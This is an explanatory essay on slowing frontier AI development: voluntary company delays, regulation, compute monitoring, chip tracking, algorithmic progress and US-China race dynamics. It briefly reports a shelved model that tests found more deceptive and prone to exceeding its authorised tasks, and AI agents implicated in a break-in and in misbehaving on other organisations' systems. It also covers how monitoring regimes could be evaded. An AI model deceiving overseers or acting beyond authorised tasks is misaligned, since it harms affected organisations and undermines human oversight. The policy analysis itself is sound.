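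Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei got something close to the auditors he wanted, but not a slower pace. Congress has not addressed this with legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that agreement on new ones was hard to reach.

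### Delays the companies chose

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a better model. OpenAI's research continued in the meantime.

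In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and safety. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

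On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a company show its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at a job without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

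None of these decisions counts as a government halt. The companies may have acted partly to avoid regulation or lawsuits, but nobody outside them can say how much that mattered.

### California, Britain and the European Union

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already filed a class action over the same break-in. Neither case stops OpenAI from developing AI, but large damages could change what is profitable. In the two-year example in the previous section, the company preferred to release its model at once because it paid for only 5% of any harm. If a court made it pay for more than 20%, it would do better to test the model first.

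A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is too little to influence a company with billions of dollars in revenue. It does not limit training or require permission to release a model.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November that countries agree to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. He has suggested that a British law on AI should come after the international principles. The compact is still a proposal, and its published outline contains no limits on training.

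Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market, which gives the EU a clearer legal basis for a suspension than the one Lutnick used.

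The EU has moved to delay other parts of the act. The rules on high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply in August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

### Bans on building data centres

A government could also slow AI by restricting the data centres it runs in. Local opponents complain mainly about noise and the demand for electricity and water. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted for a temporary ban on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it. Some towns and counties have imposed their own bans.

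Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because they used so much electricity, and began accepting a few again in 2022. Developers built many in Johor instead, just across the border in Malaysia. The ban was not about AI, and it probably did little to reduce the amount of computing in the region.

A moratorium on data centre construction is also a poorly targeted way to make AI safer. It would block new data centres for storing hospital records as well as those for training dangerous models, and companies could still train such models in existing data centres.

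### What each measure touched

| Measure | Stage affected | Binding? | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Release in one country | Yes | About four weeks |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release | Yes | 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Release | Not formally | 13 days |
| US testing framework | Release | No | Up to 30 days per model |
| White House accord | Company controls and audits | No | No delay required |
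| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Company's choice | Successor out within weeks |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training | Company's choice | At least six weeks |
| California's suit | Liability for harm | If the state wins | Pending |
| Manchester Compact | General principles | Not yet agreed | None so far |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Mainly release | Yes | No fixed delay |
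| Maine's data-centre ban | Construction | It would have been | Vetoed |
| Singapore's data-centre pause | Construction | Yes | About three years |

Every government that delayed a frontier model did so by restricting its release, for no more than about four weeks. Only Anthropic's voluntary delay applied to training. Controlling release makes sense if the main danger is that criminals or foreign spies will use a model. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. To prevent that kind of accident, a government would have to regulate how companies train and test models before release.

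## Could a slowdown of AI be enforced?

When a government delays a model's release, everyone can tell, because customers cannot use it. But training happens inside a data centre, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company announces the result. To regulate training, a state would have to find the chips and know what they were being used for.

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works out what enforcing a slowdown would take. He asks whether governments could still restrain frontier AI if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous, and which developments would make that impossible. (He is not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay.)

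### What a state would have to control

Under Barnett's regime, governments would:

- ban training runs above a set amount of compute
- move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres
- install monitoring that reveals forbidden training or tampering
- track new chips from the factory, so that they go only to monitored data centres
- restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on making general-purpose AI more capable
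- let other countries check all of this.

A limit on training depends on the other rules, because it is little use if a company has chips nobody knows about. Barnett adds that a government would need almost the same system just to slow AI down or to make companies use particular safety methods, because it would still have to check what the large clusters were doing.

A large training run is conspicuous. An NVIDIA chip of the 2022 generation performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images, power connections and purchase records could help a government find such a site.

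### Why the chip supply helps

Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and most of them belong to TSMC of Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips where they are made. Barnett thinks a simpler way to make the chips is unlikely to emerge soon, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

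The concentrated supply of AI chips also gives governments a way to enforce a slowdown. Members of the Montreal Protocol refused to sell CFCs to countries that stayed out, and the countries that control chipmaking could do the same with AI chips.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, but smugglers have moved some chips, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Small counting errors could matter, as they do when nuclear inspectors track plutonium. If the world had 20 million chips like those in the example and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 200,000 would be enough for six runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, provided their owners could bring them together.

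Barnett wants governments to start looking for existing chip stockpiles now and to require new chips to report their location. He would also have small customers rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in places that inspectors can visit.

### Why training is easier to restrict than inference

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch a limited number of large sites, but preventing anyone from using an existing model may require watching every small cluster that could run it.

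Deleting a finished model is also difficult. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Normal training also leaves many copies on different machines, and even an honest company could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

He therefore wants the limit to apply before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help someone build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is harmless in conversation but very good at AI research would qualify.

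Restricting inference by limiting large clusters of chips would curb some dangerous uses of AI. A few chips can run only a few copies of a large model, and running a million copies takes a data centre. Such limits would not curb dangerous uses that need only one copy.

The monitoring equipment is not ready, and Barnett says that current versions are prototypes and demonstrations. The equipment would have to distinguish training from inference without exposing a company's secrets or its customers' data, and withstand a government trying to defeat it. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model learns from the results of huge numbers of attempts at a task, and each attempt is inference. If governments could not trust the monitors, they could demand to see everything that ran on the chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors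 confirm it, but then people would lose the use of existing AI as well.

### How quickly a fixed limit would go out of date

The main weakness of any limit on training compute is algorithmic progress, which makes a limit that is strict today looser every year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, which gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, after three years. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies these estimates to the same ability, using the chip from the earlier example.

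| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed after three years | Time for the need to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,100 for 100 days | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 130 for 100 days | 15 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | One for 13 days | 7 months |

Suppose a government thinks a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations and, to be safe, limits training runs to 10²⁵. If the operations required fall by a factor of 3 each year, a permitted run could produce the ability after about two years. If they fall by a factor of 60, it could do so after seven months. To keep the same margin, the government would have to divide its limit by the same factor every year. Lowering the limit on paper is easy, but each reduction adds smaller clusters that inspectors have to find. After three years, they would be looking for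 a substantial installation if the yearly factor were 3, something that fits in a small room if it were 6, and a single chip if it were 60.

The highest rate is probably misleading for this purpose. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 and found a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. The older figure of about three covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post objected that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficiently trained model is the first to reach some ability, the next one to match it will look like a huge improvement. A limit based on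 the most efficient known method would not go out of date so fast.

The calculation also assumes that a new method saves as much compute in a small run as in a large one, but many methods save less in small runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, improved efficiency 10 to 50 times at large scale, and that some methods help little or do harm at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and data collections from different years in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to 44 times in six years, or less than twofold a year. The experiment used only published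 methods and fairly easy tests, and it left out later stages of training, so it does not overturn the sixfold estimate for large models. But it suggests that dangerous abilities would take longer to reach very small machines than the table implies.

### What has driven recent progress

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation used. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, likewise attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms.

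A rule that applies only from 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss most of a leading company's new models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

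The disclosure alarmed some people who favour an international agreement. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote on LessWrong that such agreements rest on the assumption that untracked clusters are too small to be dangerous, and wondered whether that was already false. Another user replied that Anthropic had said only "most" of its models, so the largest ones might have taken more than 10²⁶. Even a run somewhat below 10²⁶ needs thousands of chips for months, so the figures don't show that anyone can train a frontier model on a small, hidden cluster. They do show that regulators have set their thresholds too high and have less time than they thought.

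Progress may also be speeding up. OpenAI has published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculate that prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this acceleration, but the measurements alone don't show how much came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

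### Could governments slow algorithmic progress too?

Researchers need compute to discover better methods as well as to use them, because they have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses the connection with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

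d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is how much current methods get out of each unit of training compute, and *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. *λ* is how much running more experiments helps, and *β* is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. *A* can keep multiplying as long as *E* keeps growing. If a government freezes *E*, methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

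For example, suppose *β* is 1 and methods are improving sixfold a year when the freeze begins. From then on, *A* rises by the same amount every year instead of multiplying. After three years, the ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵, compared with 4.6 × 10²³ without the freeze. The value of *β* is only an illustration, and the equation leaves out the researchers. Even so, limiting all research compute could keep a threshold useful for much longer than limiting single training runs, which leaves companies free to do thousands of small experiments.

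Barnett would restrict some of the research directly, and thinks governments would need to do so to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might be noticed. But research is much harder to observe than a data centre. The biologists who paused their work before Asilomar could expect anyone who cheated to be exposed when they published, whereas AI companies already keep their best methods secret. Patel and Han found that much of the progress has come from collecting and filtering data, which looks like ordinary office work.

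Interviewing people would also achieve little if AI did the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now produce on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, because AI does much of the work. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a government could restrict them through their compute, but it would have to monitor inference.

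### Proposals for the United States

Most of this machinery is for agreements between countries that do not trust each other. A government dealing only with companies on its own territory can use simpler methods, such as sending in auditors and punishing anyone who lies to them. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, has made the most detailed proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on its larger plan, an international one to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes what the United States could do by itself.

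The simplest of the paper's four options is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. It would take little preparation, but the paper describes it only as a stopgap.

Another option is to regulate how companies divide their compute. They might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors may find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its products would then give the improvements to its competitors.

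A government could instead let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a large effect if AI began to improve itself quickly. People who doubt that AI will do so would therefore expect to lose little by accepting the rule.

The most ambitious option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. Lifland and colleagues accept that this risk is enormous by aviation standards. They chose the number because they think the United States could not go much slower without falling behind China, and because in their example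 a full-speed race carries a risk of 75%.

In August, Lifland and colleagues called a well-run risk limit the ideal system. By November the same organisation had published Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which argues against a similar system in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgments while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval. A rule about shares of compute is cruder, but it is clearer whether a company has broken it.

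Larsen and Dean (2026) explain in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how auditors could check compliance. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals. In their example, the share of a company's compute spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They acknowledge having no crisp definition of capabilities research, and they count anything that helps with both capabilities and safety as capabilities.

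The economist Li Gan questions whether compute for extra safety work should come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can free up this compute by cutting that research or by serving its customers less. Cutting research gives safety researchers more time but also delays better services for customers. In the main example, taking the compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cut research. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on having more time will prefer to cut capabilities research.

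### How much time each measure might gain

Anthropic has decided to postpone its next large training run by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, so the training run can begin with better methods than it would have had.

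The table compares this with the AI Futures Project's estimates for other measures. An "intelligence explosion" is a period of very fast improvement in which AI does the work of developing AI.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
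| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Limiting research on capabilities to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

Lifland expects the waiting periods to have a larger effect later on, with the 14-day wait delaying the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks and the longer wait delaying it by three and a half to five months. He assumes that companies would apply the rule to every improvement in a model throughout this period, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

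All these numbers come from one group's model of events that have not happened, and the group wants AI to slow down. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, and it suggests that a government gains more time by restricting the research that produces better models than by postponing a single training run. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a limit on compute to a waiting period. They would ideally use both, because the limit works at once and the wait matters more as AI takes over the research.

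### Which changes a government could undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread without people |
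| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training across scattered clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; power spreading to more countries |
| Reversible | Defeated chip monitors; company lobbying; refusal of inspections; lack of punishment for violations |

These are one researcher's judgments, but they fit the history of other technologies. Most of the reversible developments are political, and governments often change their minds. The developments that Barnett considers nearly irreversible involve knowledge or software that people can copy, as they copied British spinning machines and American encryption. A government that waits for stronger political support may therefore get it only after losing the technical means to enforce a slowdown. Nobody can say when that would happen, because nobody knows how many untracked chips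 are too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developers train it.

The measures Barnett recommends for now would not stop any training. Besides tracking chips, he wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitors and make companies report what their models can do. He suggests placing permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the NRC does at American nuclear plants. IFP, which also worries about losing the benefits of AI, recommends much of the same preparation. It proposes that government and industry build one data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify, which would at least test whether the monitors work.

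### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general argument for preparing in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name. He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the safety research, and that building the next generation too soon could end humanity. People should therefore have a way to slow down when they need to. He calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is strong even for someone who does not want to use them yet.

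Carlsmith argues that someone who accepts that humanity may need to slow AI to survive, but still opposes doing so, is in effect saying "our plan is to die". An opponent could answer that a bad attempt at restraint might make survival less likely. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously, and most of his doubts are about whether restraint would work in practice.

One of them is that untracked chips become more useful as algorithms improve, so an agreement that begins with an acceptable amount of cheating may not stay acceptable. He thinks this could limit how long an agreement lasts, particularly between countries that expect each other to cheat.

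He also worries about concentrated power. An agreement that only stops progress is relatively simple. If governments also want to approve further progress once it is safe, some institution has to examine new systems and decide who may build them. Its members might have to share secret algorithms, and very few groups might end up controlling development. An institution with that much control over AI could abuse its power, and the monitoring that makes the agreement enforceable would make the institution harder to resist. Lifland and colleagues see a smaller version of this danger in domestic regulation, where officials could use vague risk assessments to punish a company they dislike. Lifland and colleagues think equal limits on compute would be harder to abuse.

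A temporary halt can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that allows sudden progress when the restriction ends. In the earlier example, if methods improved sixfold a year during a three-year limit on training, developers could then get 216 times as much from each chip, and they might have many more chips. They could make several years of progress in a few months, leaving little time for anyone to adapt. A government could reduce this risk by raising the limit gradually.

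Finally, Carlsmith fears that a badly designed restriction would provoke a backlash and make AI safety a partisan cause without making anyone safer. IFP worries about a backlash against AI itself, in which AI causes serious disruption and frightened politicians impose something crude, such as a ban on all new data centres. The first risk is a reason not to act on weak evidence, and the second is a reason to have a workable plan ready before the public demands one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI sooner or later, and warns that they will use whatever flawed plan is available if nobody has worked out the details by then.

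## Would rival countries carry on regardless?

A government that could enforce a slowdown at home may still refuse to if it expects a rival to keep going. "We can't pause," Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that his remark could mean either that the United States would slow down if China agreed to do the same, or that it would race in any case. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these two positions.

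### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The assumptions, in arbitrary units, are:

- Racing brings a country the benefits of AI sooner, which is worth 10 to it.
- If only one country races, it gains a lead worth 30 and the other loses 30.
- A catastrophe would cost each country 200. Its chance is 10% if one country races, 15% if both do and zero if neither does.

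If only the United States races, it gets 10 + 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 20, while China gets −30 − 20 = −50. Each cell of the table lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −50, 20 |
| **US races** | 20, −50 | −20, −20 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (20 instead of 0) or races (−20 instead of −50). China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and end up with −20, although both would have had 0 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

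Now suppose AI is more dangerous, so that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if one country races and 35% if both do. Everything else stays the same.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −90, −20 |
| **US races** | −20, −90 | −60, −60 |

If a country expects the other to hold back, it now does best by holding back too, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement. But if it expects the other to race, it will still race, because one racer creates most of the danger, and holding back alone would give up the lead for little extra safety. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, an article on the slowdown calls of September 2026, John Strand, who owns a security company, similarly says that slowing down works only if each side believes the other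 will slow down too.

A belief in greater danger can make mutual restraint stable, but so can a belief that a lead is worth less. In the first game, racing alone is not worthwhile if the lead is worth less than 10, perhaps because a few months' advantage in AI models does not bring military dominance. Restraint can also be stable if each government expects its rival to catch any cheating and start racing before the lead matters. Cheating in the first game then yields 20 if the rival misses it and −20 if the rival catches it, so it is not worthwhile when the chance of detection is above 50%. Chip monitoring would make detection more likely if it worked.

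Both governments need to hold such beliefs. If the American government thinks the second table is right but the Chinese government believes the first, China will race whatever happens, and America's best response is to race too.

### How far behind is China?

American companies have the best models, but their lead is short. Dan Wang estimates it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, says "several months or more".

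The difference in compute is much larger. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77% and 12% of total compute, or about six to one. Wang's figure is seven to one, and a Forethought estimate from October 2026 is nine to one. These sources do not all measure the same thing, so the rising numbers are weak evidence that the gap is growing.

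Part of the difference is due to spending. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The five American companies building most of the data centres are each spending, on average, ten times that yearly amount in 2026.

Another part of the explanation is US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. The most advanced chip they can now buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips, and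 that it was "probably many years behind".

CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, expected the controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese models if technical trends continued. The gap has not clearly widened so far. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, a figure within Wang's range for November.

Chinese companies have several ways around the controls, including smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The AI Futures Project expected China's share of chips to stay about the same until 2027, even if smuggling continued and Chinese factories produced more.

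Chinese companies can rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre, which is easier than smuggling them into China. In November 2026 the US export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to restrict this, though it is too recent to judge. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

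Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. White House officials accused them of doing this on a large scale after Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, since it copies abilities that someone else has already paid to develop.

Britain's export bans on machinery failed largely because a mechanic could rebuild a spinning machine from memory. Nobody can rebuild a chip factory that way, so American export controls have a better chance of delaying a rival. But they also give China a reason to build its own industry. British manufacturers warned their government that its bans would have the same effect abroad.

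### Could the United States afford to slow down alone?

Avi Parrack thinks the United States could slow AI research while companies continue to sell and use AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the main American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

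More compute speeds up research because a company can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Doubling compute less than doubles the speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. These figures imply that speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. The table applies that rule to an American lab that cuts back its research while the Chinese lab continues as before.

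| Share of its present research compute the American lab keeps | Research compute compared with the Chinese lab | Research speed compared with the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | The same | The same |

On this estimate, the American lab could move more than two-thirds of its research compute to safety, security or serving customers and still match the Chinese lab's speed. This is close to the cut in Larsen and Dean's example, which leaves capabilities research with about 30% of its former compute.

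Parrack adds that compute would still be an advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spends half its unit on research and one American lab matches it, China has 0.5 left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The United States could then run many more AI systems in its economy and armed forces. If four American labs each matched the Chinese spending separately, the ratio would fall to 14.

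He also thinks a slower pace might delay labs only a little, because haste causes setbacks. Forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models against spies, which matters because a lead is worth little if another government can steal the model's weights.

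Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. The answer depends on how American compute is divided among labs. If the leading American lab had a quarter of the country's 9 units, it would have 2.25 times as much compute as all of China, which has 1 unit, and could still do research about 1.5 times as fast. If it had only a tenth, a pooled Chinese project would have slightly more compute.

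He also says export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. Companies install so many new chips each year that an advantage in existing chips could shrink quickly if China could buy chips freely. The argument for a unilateral slowdown therefore depends on keeping the controls.

Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. Nobody can measure that lead precisely, and a secret Chinese project might be more advanced than the country's published models. A government that believed it was nine months ahead could pause for six months and then discover that its lead had been only five.

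The past few years also cast doubt on Parrack's estimate. If American labs do research almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown, but it has stayed at around seven months. One explanation is that improvements get harder to find, so the leader has to work faster to stay the same distance ahead. In that case, China would also slow down as it caught up. Another explanation is that China learns from American models and papers. If it relies heavily on copying them, an American slowdown would leave China less to copy and slow it down too, although it would narrow the gap while it copied earlier work. Parrack's conclusion that the United States has some room to slow down seems reasonable, but 29% is too precise to use as a target.

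### The case that restraint would hand China the lead

Many people in American politics think the country has no room to slow down. Trump responded to the September slowdown calls by saying that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Winning the Race*, his administration's 2025 AI action plan, treated American dominance in AI as a matter of national security. David Sacks, who helped write the plan, later helped persuade Trump to shelve the testing order in May.

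Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that even a short delay might be disastrous. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who compares AI with the Cold War missile race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more and caught up. But if each generation of AI helps build the next, the leader keeps improving faster, and a country that falls behind may never recover.

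Brose has a commercial interest in the race because Anduril sells AI weapons, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. If he is right, a lead is worth far more than 30 in the game above, and the temptation to race is stronger. However, the same feedback would make AI more dangerous, because developers would have less time to understand each generation before it built the next. The feedback would also favour the country with the most compute, currently the United States. His argument is stronger against a complete American halt than against the partial slowdown Parrack describes.

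The value of the lead is disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also determine how powerful a country is. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

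### China's reaction

In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown but also said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger for the United States and the world". The Chinese government dismissed the slowdown calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The suspicion is easy to understand from the Chinese government's position, because the leading company in a race was asking for a slower pace while warning that its rival must not win.

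But Chinese leaders have also said that AI can be dangerous. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for shared international rules and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean this, because an AI system that caused chaos in China could threaten the party's rule. The party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from a hurried American company than from a Chinese one it can supervise. If so, it has a motive to slow American development, though not necessarily its own.

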